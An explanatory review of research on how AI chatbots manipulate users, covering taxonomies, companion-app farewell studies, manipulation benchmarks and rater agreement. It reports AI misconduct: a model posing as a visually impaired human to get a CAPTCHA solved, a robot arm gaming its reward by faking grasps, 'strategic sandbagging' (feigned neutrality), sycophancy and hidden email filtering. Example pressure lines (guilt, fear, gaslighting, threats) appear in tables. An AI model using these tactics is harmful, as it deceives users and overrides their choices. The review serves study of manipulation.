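*False authority* means presenting a claim as expert when there is no expertise behind it. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a test covering 15 manipulation strategies, defines it as inventing or exaggerating credentials, permissions or outside sources to stop the user from questioning a claim. It works because people reasonably check an expert's claims less. For example, a chatbot might write, "As a licensed pharmacist, I can tell you that these two medicines are safe together." El-Sayed and colleagues also put confident nonsense under this heading. It is harder to spot because a model may sound just as confident when it is right.

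*Fabricated evidence* is information that a system makes up, or can't support, and presents as fact. A chatbot might write that a trial of 4,000 people found that a supplement halves the risk of a stroke, when no such trial took place. The user may give this claim the weight a real trial would deserve and still reach the wrong conclusion. El-Sayed and colleagues have no separate entry for fabricated evidence, but they list two abilities that make it possible: writing believable answers in any context, and producing realistic voices or images without marking them as synthetic.

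They also mention a lawyer who adopted a poor legal strategy because a chatbot had given him nonexistent cases. They write that the chatbot "manipulated" him, but a footnote describes a stricter view, in which a false statement between people counts as deception only if it is deliberate and malicious. Nothing suggests that the chatbot meant the lawyer any harm, though it misled him as thoroughly as a lie would have. Yue and colleagues use a broader rule for fabrication. It includes unverified conclusions that a model states with certainty, which must cover a good deal of ordinary conversation.

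A system *misrepresents its identity* when it pretends to be human, impersonates a particular person or claims to be sentient. People then give it the trust or sympathy that such a person would deserve. A scammer might use a cloned voice to tell a father, "It's me, I've lost my phone and I need money." In a case that El-Sayed and colleagues take from OpenAI, a language model needed someone to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. It led a person to believe that it was a visually impaired human. The false identity hid that it was a model and gave the person a good reason to help.

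Systems can also mislead people without using language. El-Sayed and colleagues cite researchers who trained a robot arm to pick up a ball and found that it had learned to put its hand between the camera and the ball, which looked like a successful grasp from the camera's angle. The arm could learn this without any concept of an observer, as long as looking successful earned the same reward as succeeding.

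Someone who reads about the invented stroke trial and weighs it carefully is using her reason, but applying it to false information. El-Sayed and colleagues' claim that deception always bypasses a person's rational decision-making therefore seems slightly wrong. The distinction matters for her defence, because taking a day to think may help her resist pressure, but she would have to look up the trial to learn that nobody ran it.

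### Pressure

Suppose a man wants to cancel his home alarm, and the alarm company has set up its assistant to keep him as a customer. It could try any of these:

| Technique | What it is | How it affects his decision | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilt appeal | Making him feel that his choice wrongs someone | He keeps the alarm to avoid feeling guilty | "Your children trust you to keep them safe." |
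| Fear appeal | Exaggerating or inventing a danger | A burglary seems likelier than it is | "There was a break-in two streets away. Nobody here is safe now." |
| Social conformity pressure | Claiming that other people disapprove or choose differently | He goes along to avoid standing out | "Your neighbours would find it very odd." |
| Gaslighting | Undermining his sense of what is real | He stops relying on his own memory | "You told me last week that you were happy with the price." (He didn't.) |
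| Othering | Setting "us" against a worse "them" | He sees strangers as a threat | "People from that estate don't respect property as we do." |
| Scapegoating | Blaming a group for something with other causes | He stops asking about the real cause | "Your bill only went up because of that estate." |
| Threat | Announcing a harm, or the loss of a benefit, unless he complies | Cancelling now costs him something | "If you cancel, I'll stop helping you with your other devices." |
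| False promise | Guaranteeing a result or reward without grounds | He counts on a benefit he may not get | "Nobody will ever break in while you have this alarm." |
| False urgency or scarcity | Inventing a deadline or a shortage | He decides before he can check or calm down | "I can only hold this price for ten minutes." |

Akbulut and colleagues' list leaves out threats and has no separate entry for scapegoating, but it divides gaslighting into two cues, one for making users doubt their perception and one for making them doubt their environment. In the conversations about public policy, the most common cues were appeals to fear, othering and appeals to guilt.

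Guilt can influence people before they have done anything wrong. Antonetti and colleagues (2018), whom El-Sayed and colleagues cite, found that people comply more when they expect to feel guilty later, and that adding images to a written appeal keeps them persuaded for longer. Fear appeals often rely on a true event. For example, an assistant might mention a real break-in two streets away and present it as a trend.

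El-Sayed and colleagues prefer "social conformity pressure" to the more familiar "peer pressure" because an AI system can't be anyone's peer. It can only report, or invent, what a user's peers think or do. If nine in ten households on the user's street really do have alarms, the user may want to know that, because it's some evidence about the risk of burglary, though it could also be the result of effective selling by the alarm company.

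Yue and colleagues separate two kinds of gaslighting. A model can flatly deny something the user remembers, or it can blame a real problem on the user's oversensitivity or lack of professionalism. They had 13 models hold 1,000 four-turn conversations each, with versions of GPT-4o playing the user and scoring the transcripts. The scoring model found no flat denials in any of the 13,000 conversations, but it regularly found models blaming the user. Yue and colleagues suggest that safety training discourages open denial. Four turns may also be too few, because a model has little to deny so early in a conversation.

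Telling someone that anxiety is causing their concern isn't always gaslighting. A man who gets up to check his locks twenty times a night may need to hear that the locks are fine and that his anxiety is the problem.

Promises can be manipulative even when they are true. El-Sayed and colleagues include temptation in the same entry, meaning an appeal to a desire that the person himself considers inappropriate. If a betting company's chatbot offers a free bet to someone who has said he is trying to stop gambling, the company may well honour the offer. The chatbot has still used his craving against his own judgement, without deceiving him. Akbulut and colleagues count only false promises, so they would exclude this offer.

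False urgency is one of the eight cues but is missing from the 2024 table. It deserves a separate entry because it helps other techniques work by discouraging people from checking claims. If the assistant lies about burglary rates, the man could look them up that evening, unless it has convinced him that he can't wait until then. False scarcity can also make what is on offer seem more valuable.

However, real deadlines are useful information. Yue and colleagues define false urgency as "groundless" panic, but their scoring rule lists phrases such as "must act immediately" as signs of it. A chatbot should use those words with someone who describes stroke symptoms. A rater has to know whether the emergency is real to apply the rule properly.

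### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

Companion apps offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners, and many earn more when users stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studied what these chatbots write when a user tries to leave. In three sets of conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% contained a farewell, and the rate passed 50% among the longest conversations. An app can therefore often tell from a farewell that an engaged user is about to leave.

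The researchers then tested six popular apps. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, then the researchers sent a farewell from a fixed list and recorded the reply. They collected 200 replies from each app, and two people sorted them into six tactics. The share of manipulative replies was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced none. De Freitas and colleagues report an average of 37.4%, which excludes Flourish. Including it would lower the average to about 31%.

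The researchers take these replies to be part of the apps' default behaviour because they appeared after such a short conversation. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show that anybody designed the replies. On three of the apps, the researchers chatted with popular characters, some of which may have clingy personalities, and a model could also have learned such lines from romantic fiction.

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the tactics keep people talking by having 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie. Each participant then said goodbye and received either an ordinary farewell or one of five manipulative replies. They could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

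| Tactic | Share of manipulative replies on the apps | Jessie's reply in the experiment | Average time stayed | Average messages sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | 34% | Surprise that the user is leaving so soon | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
| Emotional neglect | 21% | "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds | 0.93 |
| Pressure to respond | 20% | A complaint that the user is going without answering | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
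| Fear of missing out | 16% | "Before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 98 seconds | 3.60 |
| Restraint | 13% | Jessie grabs the user's arm and refuses to let go | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
| Ignoring the farewell | 3% | Not tested | | |
| Ordinary goodbye | | Good wishes for a calm and peaceful day | 16 seconds | 0.23 |

(The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some replies used more than one tactic.)

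All five tactics kept people longer than the ordinary goodbye did. The most effective reply increased the time about sixfold, adding less than a minute and a half. De Freitas and colleagues describe the largest increase as "up to 14×", which must therefore refer to something like the number of messages.

Comparing the other replies with an ordinary goodbye may also exaggerate the effect of manipulation. The goodbye closed the conversation, whereas the other replies asked a question, made a demand or left something unsaid, and people tend to answer when someone seems to expect it. A harmless reply that invited an answer, such as "Shall I save our notes?", might have kept some participants talking too. Because the experiment didn't test such a reply, it can't show how much of the effect came from manipulation. The experiment also told participants when to say goodbye, so they hadn't decided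 to leave on their own.

In a statistical analysis of the participants' reported feelings, neither guilt nor enjoyment explained the extra messages. Anger explained them for all five tactics, and curiosity also did for the promise of "one more thing". De Freitas and colleagues also read 250 of the conversations that continued. In about three-quarters of them the participant repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% they did so politely or otherwise softened their reply. Much of the extra engagement therefore came from people trying to leave without being rude. One person told the needy version of Jessie that it had been "more than enough".

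The pleading reply was designed to cause guilt but was the least effective of the five. Guilt may work better in a longer relationship. Another experiment, with 1,160 people, found no difference between 5 and 15 minutes of prior conversation, but it tested only the curiosity tactic, so it doesn't show how people would respond to guilt after a year with the same companion.

Companies have little commercial reason to give up the curiosity tactic. In the last experiment, 1,137 people read one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app, on a scale up to 100. The average was 46 after a neutral reply, 70 after the pleading one and 74 after the one with the grabbed arm, but only 43 after the curiosity reply, "one more thing". Participants rated the curiosity reply as more manipulative than the neutral one, but evidently didn't much mind.

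They may have been right not to mind, if Jessie had something worth hearing. A friend might also say "Before you go" after remembering, as you leave, that your train is cancelled. The reply becomes manipulative when there is no message, or when the system has held back an ordinary remark to keep the user from leaving.

### Framing

*Anchoring* can work with a chatbot's first figure much as it did with the wheel of fortune. The user adjusts from that figure, but usually not far enough. A charity's chatbot might say, "Many donors start at $200. How much would you like to give?" Somebody who had planned to give $20 may now feel that $50 is modest.

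A *default* is what happens if the person doesn't choose. Changing the default takes effort, and people may read it as a recommendation. An assistant could set one by writing, "I'll renew your insurance with the same company unless you tell me not to." El-Sayed and colleagues point out that developers set defaults just by showing users examples of what to ask.

*Reference-point framing* is describing an outcome as a gain or a loss by choosing what to compare it with. People tend to prefer a certain gain to a risky one, but often take a risk to avoid a certain loss. Suppose a woman bought shares for $1,000. They rose to $1,400 last month and have since fallen to $1,200. She can sell them today, or hold them for a month, after which they are equally likely to be worth $1,400 or $1,000.

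| | Sell today | Hold for a month |
|---|---|---|
| What she ends up with | $1,200 | $1,400 or $1,000, with even odds |
| Compared with the $1,000 she paid | A certain gain of $200 | An even chance of gaining $400 or nothing |
| Compared with the $1,400 peak | A certain loss of $200 | An even chance of losing $400 or nothing |

The average result is $1,200 either way, and both descriptions are accurate. But suppose that gains and losses feel as large as the square root of their size, so that $400 feels only twice as big as $100. Compared with what she paid, selling is then worth √200, or about 14, while holding is worth half of √400, which is 10. She sells. Compared with the peak, selling is worth −14 and holding is worth −10, so she holds. (People also tend to feel losses more strongly than gains, but doubling both negative numbers wouldn't change which is better.)

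An assistant could therefore influence her decision by choosing which earlier price to mention. It would mention the $1,000 if its owner earns a commission on every sale, or the peak if its owner charges fees for as long as she stays invested. Telling her the possible final amounts, as in the first row of the table, would avoid most of the problem.

A *decoy* is an option that few people want, which somebody adds to make another option more attractive. Imagine that a woman asks an assistant about online storage, and it offers her these plans:

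- $3 a month for 100 gigabytes
- $8 a month for 1,000 gigabytes
- $9 a month for 500 gigabytes

With only the $3 and $8 plans, she would have to decide how much space she needs. The $9 plan gives her an easier comparison, because the $8 plan is both cheaper and larger than the $9 one. That makes the $8 plan feel like a bargain, although its value compared with the $3 plan hasn't changed. If she chooses the $8 plan but has 60 gigabytes of photos and rarely takes more, she'll pay an extra $60 a year for space she doesn't use.

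El-Sayed and colleagues give a looser example of a decoy, a recommendation so far from the user's tastes that it affects how she sees the others. That could happen, but a decoy is usually similar to the option it promotes and clearly worse.

*Cherry-picking* means sharing the facts that favour one conclusion and leaving out the rest. It works because people seldom ask what is missing. For example, an assistant might recommend a hotel by writing, "Guests love the quiet rooms and the breakfast," without mentioning that the hotel has no lift.

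### When a selection becomes manipulative

For most travellers, that sentence about the hotel is fine. No answer can include everything, and a missing lift matters little to someone who climbs stairs easily. But if the user has said she uses a wheelchair, the assistant has left out the one fact that decides the question. El-Sayed and colleagues' rule about exploiting biases to hide the most relevant information distinguishes these two cases.

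This rule is sensible because it makes relevance the test, and leaving things out often helps the reader. Including everything can even be a way of hiding something. If an assistant lists forty side effects of a drug and puts the dangerous interaction with the user's heart medicine thirty-first, the user will probably miss it, even though the assistant omitted nothing.

It is hard to decide what is relevant, and to whom. An auditor could check by keeping the user's needs the same and changing whose interests the assistant serves. For example, the auditor could ask twice about storage for 60 gigabytes of photos, once with the assistant instructed to promote the $8 plan and once without that instruction. If the $9 decoy appears only in the first answer, the user's needs can't explain it. This test would miss a model that favors the same plan whatever its instructions, perhaps because of its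 training data. It also requires access to the instructions, which ordinary users don't have.

The check works well when the user has a clear goal, such as storing her photos cheaply. It works badly for a question about the "most important" political issues, which El-Sayed and colleagues use to illustrate anchoring. Starting with immigration rather than housing may influence how she thinks about the election, but her needs don't determine which should come first, and citizens disagree about it. Probably the best the assistant can do is explain the order, for instance by saying that these are the issues voters name most often in polls. She can then disagree with the ranking or ask for a different one.

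Yue and colleagues' results show how easily a rater can get this wrong. One of their 15 strategies, "strategic sandbagging", describes an assistant that already favours an option but poses as neutral while it filters or hides the alternatives. It was among the three highest-scoring strategies. When they instructed one model, DeepSeek-V3.2, to be objective and complete, to respect the user's autonomy and to avoid hidden guidance, its scores for emotional blackmail and for encouraging dependence fell, but its score for this false neutrality rose.

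Yue and colleagues suggest that the increase may reflect cautious wording more than harmful manipulation. That seems likely, because they told the scoring model that even a seemingly neutral suggestion could be manipulative and that it shouldn't give zeros lightly. A scorer with those instructions can easily mistake real balance for disguised manipulation. The scorer could also read the reasoning each model wrote before replying, while the user saw only the reply, in which honest and false neutrality may look identical.

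Akbulut and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving selection off their list of cues. Raters can agree more easily about an appeal to guilt than about what an answer should have included. But in the public policy conversations, where they counted cues, the models had instructions to argue for or against a policy. A model could argue its side by leaving out every fact that favoured the other side and still have a propensity score of zero.

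## How later schemes divide the field and whether raters agree on the labels

A propensity score depends on the list of cues behind it, and since 2024 several research groups have drawn up their own lists. Yue and colleagues call theirs CogManip. *DarkBench* (Kran and colleagues, 2025) tests language models' replies for dark patterns, and *ChatbotManip* (Contro and colleagues, 2025) covers eight conversational strategies. *DarkPatterns-LLM* (Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of harmful replies sorted by the kind of harm. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) gave models tasks such as selling a defective product in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, and grouped the tasks by what a model would have to misrepresent.

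| Scheme | Sorts by | Categories | Material |
|---|---|---|---|
| El-Sayed and colleagues | Psychological route | Six mechanisms with 37 model features | Earlier research on persuasion |
| Yue and colleagues (CogManip) | Psychological route, with a separate group for hidden strategy | 15 strategies in three groups | Four-turn chats with a simulated user |
| Kran and colleagues (DarkBench) | Product design | Sneaking, sycophancy and user retention, among others | Single replies |
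| Contro and colleagues (ChatbotManip) | Psychological route | Eight strategies | Four everyday situations |
| Asif and colleagues (DarkPatterns-LLM) | Type of harm | Seven harms | 401 written examples |
| Zaman and colleagues | Speech act: describing the world or committing to an action | Assertive and commissive | Six tasks, such as bargaining and sorting email |

### Sorting by route, design, harm or speech act

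CogManip's scheme is close to the 2024 one. It has six informational strategies, such as made-up facts and false authority; five emotional ones, such as emotional blackmail; and four strategic ones, such as bluffing. Yue and colleagues wrote 200 scenarios for each of five kinds of conversation, including emotional support, shopping advice and civic questions. The scoring model gives each chat up to 10 points per strategy, for a maximum total of 150. Four of the 13 models tested averaged more than 30.

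A total like this depends on how finely the researchers divide the list. Sycophancy has two entries, apparently one for answers and one for feedback, so it can add 20 points, while false urgency can add only 10. If Yue and colleagues merged the two entries, a model that mostly flatters people would get a lower total for the same behaviour.

DarkBench applies the idea of dark patterns to language models. Akbulut and colleagues describe it as a test for manipulative design patterns such as sneaking, sycophancy and tactics for keeping users. Categories like these can group tricks that affect people in different ways. For example, a companion app might try to keep a departing user by pleading, which relies on guilt, or by promising "one more thing", which relies on curiosity. Labelling both as retention tactics helps someone decide which part of a product to change, but it doesn't explain why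 the user stayed.

Asif and colleagues sort by type of harm: legal or power-related, psychological, emotional, physical, autonomy, economic and societal. Each of their examples pairs a harmful reply with a safe one. But some of their definitions describe methods instead of harms. They define psychological harm, for example, as "gaslighting, coercion, or cognitive manipulation". Their physical harm category covers unsafe instructions, which needn't involve manipulation. They also use a separate list of eight psychological mechanisms, including anchoring and scarcity framing, for software that scans the text.

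Their benchmark tests whether models can recognise harmful replies, so a model that manipulates its own users could still do well. The six models they tested were right about 84% of the time on physical harm but only about 71% on autonomy harm. Asif and colleagues suggest this is because attacks on autonomy are subtler. Overlap between the categories may also explain part of the gap, since gaslighting someone harms her psychologically and undermines her autonomy. If the scoring marked "psychological" wrong for an example labelled as autonomy harm, it penalised a reasonable answer.

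Zaman and colleagues divide tasks by type of speech act, a distinction they take from the philosopher John Searle. An assertive speech act describes how things are, such as a seller's claim that a kettle has no defects. A commissive speech act commits the speaker to doing something, such as paying into a shared fund. The researchers classed debating, selling and rating job candidates on a committee as assertive tasks, and bargaining, sharing a common fund and sorting email as commissive.

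Zaman and colleagues then varied three conditions: whether the instructions forbade or allowed manipulation, how much the model stood to gain, and how much it needed manipulation to succeed. Across six models, the need for manipulation mattered most in the assertive tasks, while instructions and incentives mattered more in the commissive ones. They found this pattern in five tasks and predicted that it would also hold for the email task, which it did for all six models.

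That is good evidence that something separates the two groups of tasks, because the prediction could have failed. But there are only six tasks, and when Zaman and colleagues allowed for this in a statistical test of the difference between the groups, they got a p-value of 0.106, above the usual threshold of 0.05. It's also doubtful that the difference is one of speech acts. In the bargaining task, a model lies by overstating how much it values some tokens, which looks like a false assertion. In the email task, it follows a hidden instruction to keep certain messages from the user, which it can do without promising anything.

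The same experiments are evidence against giving each model a single score for manipulativeness. Zaman and colleagues ranked the models on each of the first five tasks and compared the rankings using a correlation that is 1 when two rankings match and −1 when one reverses the other. The average correlation was 0.055. The rankings for debating and sharing the fund had a correlation of −0.60, so models that ranked high on one tended to rank low on the other.

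Some of this disagreement probably comes from the measures. For the debate, Zaman and colleagues measured efficacy, or how often the model shifted the jurors' beliefs. For the shared fund, they measured how much the model kept for itself, which may be selfish without being manipulative. For the committee, they measured how much a model with a secret tie to one candidate favoured that candidate in its private ratings, before it had tried to influence anybody. One wouldn't expect these measures to rank the models the same way, and with only six models, a few changes in rank can alter a correlation a great deal.

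### Where flattery and false deadlines go

The assistant in the investment conversation used a compliment and a false deadline, but Akbulut and colleagues' list covers only the deadline. In the 2024 scheme, the compliment falls under trust and rapport. Yue and colleagues list sycophancy as an emotional strategy, while DarkBench lists it as a design pattern. Asif and colleagues include it in neither their harms nor their eight mechanisms, so they would have to classify a sycophantic reply by the damage it did, perhaps as emotional or economic harm.

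Sycophancy fits the division by speech act only when the model agrees with something false, such as a user's wrong sum, and so misdescribes the world. Telling someone that she was right to stop speaking to her sister doesn't fit, because nobody can check that against the facts and it doesn't commit the model to anything.

The deadline's label varies even more between schemes. It would presumably count as deception in the 2024 scheme, but Yue and colleagues class false urgency as emotional, in the same group as sycophancy. Asif and colleagues would class the mechanism as scarcity framing and the harm as economic.

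Classification by speech act depends on the wording. "The fund closes at midnight" describes the world, whereas "I can only hold this price for ten minutes" is closer to a statement of what the speaker will do, though both put the same pressure on the customer. So if one test finds that a model rarely uses emotional manipulation and another finds that it often does, they may both be right about the same replies.

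### Problems with the 2024 categories

El-Sayed and colleagues call one of their six mechanisms "manipulative strategies", although the whole scheme is largely about manipulation. They define deception as a kind of manipulation but list it as a separate mechanism. They also describe manipulative strategies as ways of taking advantage of biases and heuristics, but that describes anchoring and decoys just as well, and they list those under the choice environment. "Pressure" would be a clearer name, because most of the seven entries under manipulative strategies involve some kind of pressure.

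The paper's stated scope excludes only physical coercion, so including an entry for threats is consistent with it. But a footnote describes coercion through language as the use of "forceful and threatening verbal tactics". By that description, at least some threats belong under coercion rather than manipulation in the paper's tree of influence.

Other entries overlap. Suppose a companion chatbot writes, "I love you, and I really do feel lonely when you leave." This is a relational statement (listed under trust and rapport), a simulated feeling (anthropomorphism) and a claim to sentience (deception). El-Sayed and colleagues acknowledge that features can overlap and serve several mechanisms, and say they listed each one where it seemed most appropriate. But they rank deception as a higher risk than the other two, so the priority a developer gives this sentence could depend on which row someone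 chose for it.

Overlap does little harm if a developer uses the scheme as a checklist, since she can examine a sentence more than once. It matters more for counting, because in CogManip a sentence that fits three strategies can add three to the total. Akbulut and colleagues' overall rate avoids this problem.

Some entries also depend on intentions that a transcript doesn't show. El-Sayed and colleagues define flattery between people as insincere praise, but a rater can't see insincerity in "You have a real feel for markets," and it isn't obvious what sincerity would mean for a model. Two of CogManip's three highest-scoring strategies, tactical deception and strategic sandbagging (feigning neutrality to hide a preference), have the same problem. A rater can't confidently apply either label without knowing what the model intended.

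Yue and colleagues let the scorer read each model's reasoning, which may help if the reasoning accurately reflects how the model chose its words. But a user with a complaint has only the conversation, so she couldn't apply the labels the same way.

### How far raters agree

A scheme with untidy categories can still be useful if different people apply its labels the same way. Asif and colleagues report a kappa of 0.68 among their experts, which is fairly good agreement. But their collection includes scenarios that experts wrote to illustrate manipulation, and these are probably easier to label than ordinary conversations.

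Akbulut and colleagues used a language model as the judge, so they checked its labels against people's. They collected 5,401 annotations on 499 replies, some from simulated conversations and some from early versions of their experiments. One part of the check used clear examples with and without each cue, which two to five outside experts had labelled. The judge was correct 94.8% of the time. When it marked a cue, it was right 92.8% of the time (precision), and it found 93.8% of the cues that were present (recall).

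They also built a harder "challenge set", with up to 100 replies for each cue. An earlier version of the judge had marked all of these replies as containing the cue, so the set had many borderline cases and no obvious negatives. Two people labelled each reply using written definitions and examples. The updated judge's labels matched theirs only 57.3% of the time, with a precision of 69.9%.

Neither accuracy figure applies directly to real conversations, which contain both easy and hard cases. It's also unclear whether the judge or the people made most of the mistakes on the hard ones. To investigate, Akbulut and colleagues asked experts to label a small number of replies from the challenge set, and compared their labels with those of the judge and of laypeople. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

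alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Suppose two raters each label 100 replies as having a cue or not, and half of all their labels are "present". If they had assigned those labels at random, they would disagree on about 50 replies. If they actually disagree on 10, alpha is 1 − 10/50, or 0.8. Alpha is 1 when they never disagree, 0 when they disagree as often as they would by chance, and negative when they disagree more often than that.

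Alpha was 0.15 between the experts and the judge, and −0.046 between the experts and the laypeople. In the example with 100 replies, the experts would disagree with the judge on about 42 and with the laypeople on about 52. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that the judge has captured a "more stable, albeit conservative" idea of the cues than laypeople have. That seems too favorable to the judge, because an alpha of 0.15 is still close to chance-level agreement, and with so few replies the gap between the two figures could easily be random.

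The low figures may also make the raters look worse than they are. If 90% of the labels mark a cue as present, two raters would agree on 82 of the 100 replies by chance, so agreeing on 82 would give them an alpha of 0. The labels may well be this lopsided, since each reply was chosen because an earlier judge had marked it. Still, the result suggests that the experts and laypeople didn't separate the hard cases in the same way. This makes the 57.3% hard to interpret, because laypeople apparently set the standard for it.

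Some of the disagreement probably comes from the definitions. An appeal to fear must stimulate "excessive" negative emotion, and scapegoating means laying blame "unfairly", so raters first have to decide how much fear a policy deserves or who is at fault. False urgency is defined as pressing someone to act by emphasising a limited timeframe, and the definition does not explicitly require the deadline to be false. A rater who applies it strictly could mark a truthful reminder that voter registration closes on Friday as false urgency.

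The cue that Akbulut and colleagues call doubt in one's environment has a similar problem. It covers raising questions about the validity of information from other people or from institutions such as the news media, which includes both conspiracy-mongering and telling someone that a newspaper got a figure wrong. In some of their simulated conversations, the model had no side to argue and only had to help a simulated user decide. The judge marked few cues in these, but doubt in the environment was more prominent among them than when the model was trying to persuade. This may be because a helpful assistant often questions its sources.

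Even a judge that does well on clear cases can give a misleading rate when cues are rare. If the three figures for the clear examples all come from one pooled set, about 39% of those examples contained the cue, and the judge wrongly marked 4–5% of the rest as containing it. In ordinary use, the share with a cue may be much smaller.

Suppose a model writes 1,000 replies and 50 of them (5%) contain a cue. A judge with a recall of 93.8% finds about 47 of the 50. If it also wrongly marks 5% of the 950 clean replies, that adds about 47 false alarms. The observed rate is then about 9.4%, nearly twice the true rate. About half of the marked replies contain no cue because the judge, though no worse than before, has many more clean replies to label.

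Akbulut and colleagues found cues in 8.8% of replies when they gave the model a side to argue but didn't tell it to manipulate. The illustration doesn't show that half of these were false alarms. The judge marked only 1.9% of replies when the model had no side to argue in the simulated conversations, so it can't have wrongly marked 5% of clean replies there. Replies that argue for a policy could cause more false alarms, though, because they probably contain more borderline sentences. False alarms matter less for the 30.3% that the researchers found when they told the model to use manipulative cues, because a 5% rate couldn't account for most of that.

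Researchers can avoid relying on a judge by using tasks with known facts. In Zaman and colleagues' selling task, a scripted buyer asks the model five questions about a product, and a program checks each answer against the product's specifications. But checking facts can't determine whether an appeal to guilt was excessive.

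## Tracing mechanisms to economic, psychological, political and autonomy harms

Even if raters agreed on every label, they would still need a list of harms and a way to link it to the list of mechanisms before they could tell how a technique affects people's money, health or votes.

### Eight types of harm

El-Sayed and colleagues divide the harms of AI persuasion, whether honest or manipulative, into eight types and illustrate each with short cases, many of them hypothetical.

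*Economic harm* limits a person's or a society's access to money and resources, or their participation in financial decisions. For example, a mental health chatbot persuades a user to spend less time in public places to avoid anxiety attacks, and the user eventually quits their job and runs into financial trouble. The conversation need not mention money, so a developer who tested only the chatbot's financial advice would miss this harm.

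*Psychological harm* is damage to someone's mental or emotional well-being. In one example, a chatbot persuades people not to seek professional help by repeatedly agreeing with their feeling that nobody understands their situation. El-Sayed and colleagues write that the chatbot does this "inadvertently", which is consistent with their definition of manipulation, which leaves out intent.

*Political harm* affects either people's political decisions or public debate and institutions. Suppose a chatbot meant to match users with the party closest to their views persuades a user to vote for a candidate who campaigned against one of her core values. Judging the vote by her values avoids having to decide which candidate was better. But many voters can't find a candidate who shares all their core values, so the vote harmed her only if she would have chosen differently after an honest comparison.

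*Autonomy harm* weakens people's ability to make their own informed choices. In an example from El-Sayed and colleagues, an AI manipulates users into relying on it more and more for decisions about jobs and partners. The users may no longer know important facts about their own circumstances ("cognitive detachment"), get worse at thinking them through ("deskilling"), or lose the inclination to try ("inertia").

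The other four types are:

- Physical harm, to someone's body or life: a user follows a model's incorrect treatment plan and doesn't get treatment that works.
- Environmental harm, to living things or the climate: an AI persuades farmers to use an unsafe pesticide.
- Sociocultural harm, to social cohesion or a community's well-being: a romantic companion convinces a user that nobody else cares about them as much, so that they'll keep chatting.
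- Privacy harm, to someone's right to privacy: an AI persuades a user to give away passwords.

### Connecting mechanisms with harms

El-Sayed and colleagues list these harms in one table and their mechanisms in another. Their examples link some harms to mechanisms, but they don't provide a full matrix. The chatbot that agrees with lonely users is clearly using validation, but in most of the other examples they write only that an AI "persuades" or "manipulates" somebody. A developer therefore can't look up which harms flattery tends to lead to. Similarly, Asif and colleagues report how well models detect manipulation for each type of harm, but not for each mechanism.

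The matrix below fills in 16 of the possible links. "Experiment" means that researchers varied the mechanism and measured something related to the harm, and "incident" means that somebody reported a real case. "Story" marks a plausible route that none of the studies named so far tests separately, though other studies may have. The incidents come from *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025), which classified 499 publicly reported cases.

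| | Economic | Psychological | Political | Autonomy, in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery and validation | Story: an investor trusts a tip from an assistant that praises her | Experiment: slightly lower satisfaction with social contact | Experiment: more extreme opinions in one study, no clear change in another | Experiment: slightly more preference for a chatbot's advice over that of friends and family |
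| Deception | Incident: deepfake scams | Incident: distress among victims of scams and extortion | Incident: fake recordings and images of politicians | Story: people stop checking facts because a false expert sounds so sure |
| Pressure | Story: a false deadline rushes a purchase | Experiment: anger at a companion that won't accept a goodbye | Story: an exaggerated danger changes a vote | Story: guilt keeps someone reliant on a companion |
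| Framing | Story: a decoy sells an oversized storage plan | Story: an assistant describes a setback only as a loss, and the user despairs | Story: the order of issues affects what a voter considers | Story: convenient defaults get someone out of the habit of choosing |

More than half of the cells are stories, and the experiments are weaker evidence of harm than their label suggests. They measured moods and attitudes and mostly found small effects. No participant lost a job or needed treatment, and brief anger at a chatbot hardly counts as psychological harm. The framing row looks especially sparse, although psychologists have studied framing without AI for decades.

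One might expect a randomised trial by Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, to turn some of these stories into experiments. Its 233 participants considered hypothetical financial or emotional problems, each with one good option and three harmful ones. They then talked to a neutral assistant or to one with a hidden aim of steering them towards a harmful option. In the emotional scenarios, people switched to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases with the manipulative assistant and 12.8% with the neutral one. In the financial scenarios the figures were 61.4% and 28.3%. (The abstract instead gives 62.3% and 35.8%.)

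The trial is good evidence that an assistant with a harmful aim can worsen people's choices, at least hypothetical ones. But the assistant could use any tactic, so the trial doesn't show which mechanism was responsible. A third assistant also received a list of established manipulation strategies. In the financial scenarios, 29.8% of its replies tried to make the user feel good, 3.9% used fabricated information and 3.0% used urgency. This assistant moved about as many people to harmful options as the one without the list.

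### Autonomy as both process and outcome

Harm to autonomy appears twice in the 2024 scheme, as a process harm that manipulation causes during the conversation and as one of the eight outcome harms, which may take months or years to develop.

Manipulation can occur without lasting harm to a person's autonomy, and that harm can occur without manipulation. A man who falls for a false deadline may become more careful and make better decisions for the rest of his life. A woman who gets honest, excellent career advice from an assistant for five years may lose the habit of deciding for herself, even though the assistant never manipulated her. El-Sayed and colleagues' case covers only people whom an AI manipulates into relying on it, but they accept elsewhere that rational persuasion can have harmful outcomes, so her loss should count as a harm too.

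Something like her situation occurs in real conversations. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma and McCain, who worked at Anthropic, and their colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. In one group of conversations, users kept asking Claude to write their romantic messages word for word, over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, including instructions to wait three or four hours before sending one. Some people who sent messages Claude had drafted later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

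Sharma and colleagues also explain why losing a skill doesn't always reduce autonomy. Someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS can still go where she wants. In their view, the loss matters when people need the skill to see their situation accurately, work out what they value, or act on it. An AI assistant might therefore harm someone's autonomy if she can no longer tell whether she likes her job without asking it.

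Anyone counting autonomy harms needs to specify which kind they mean. Otherwise they could count a single false deadline twice, once for undermining a decision and again for creating a dependence that may never develop.

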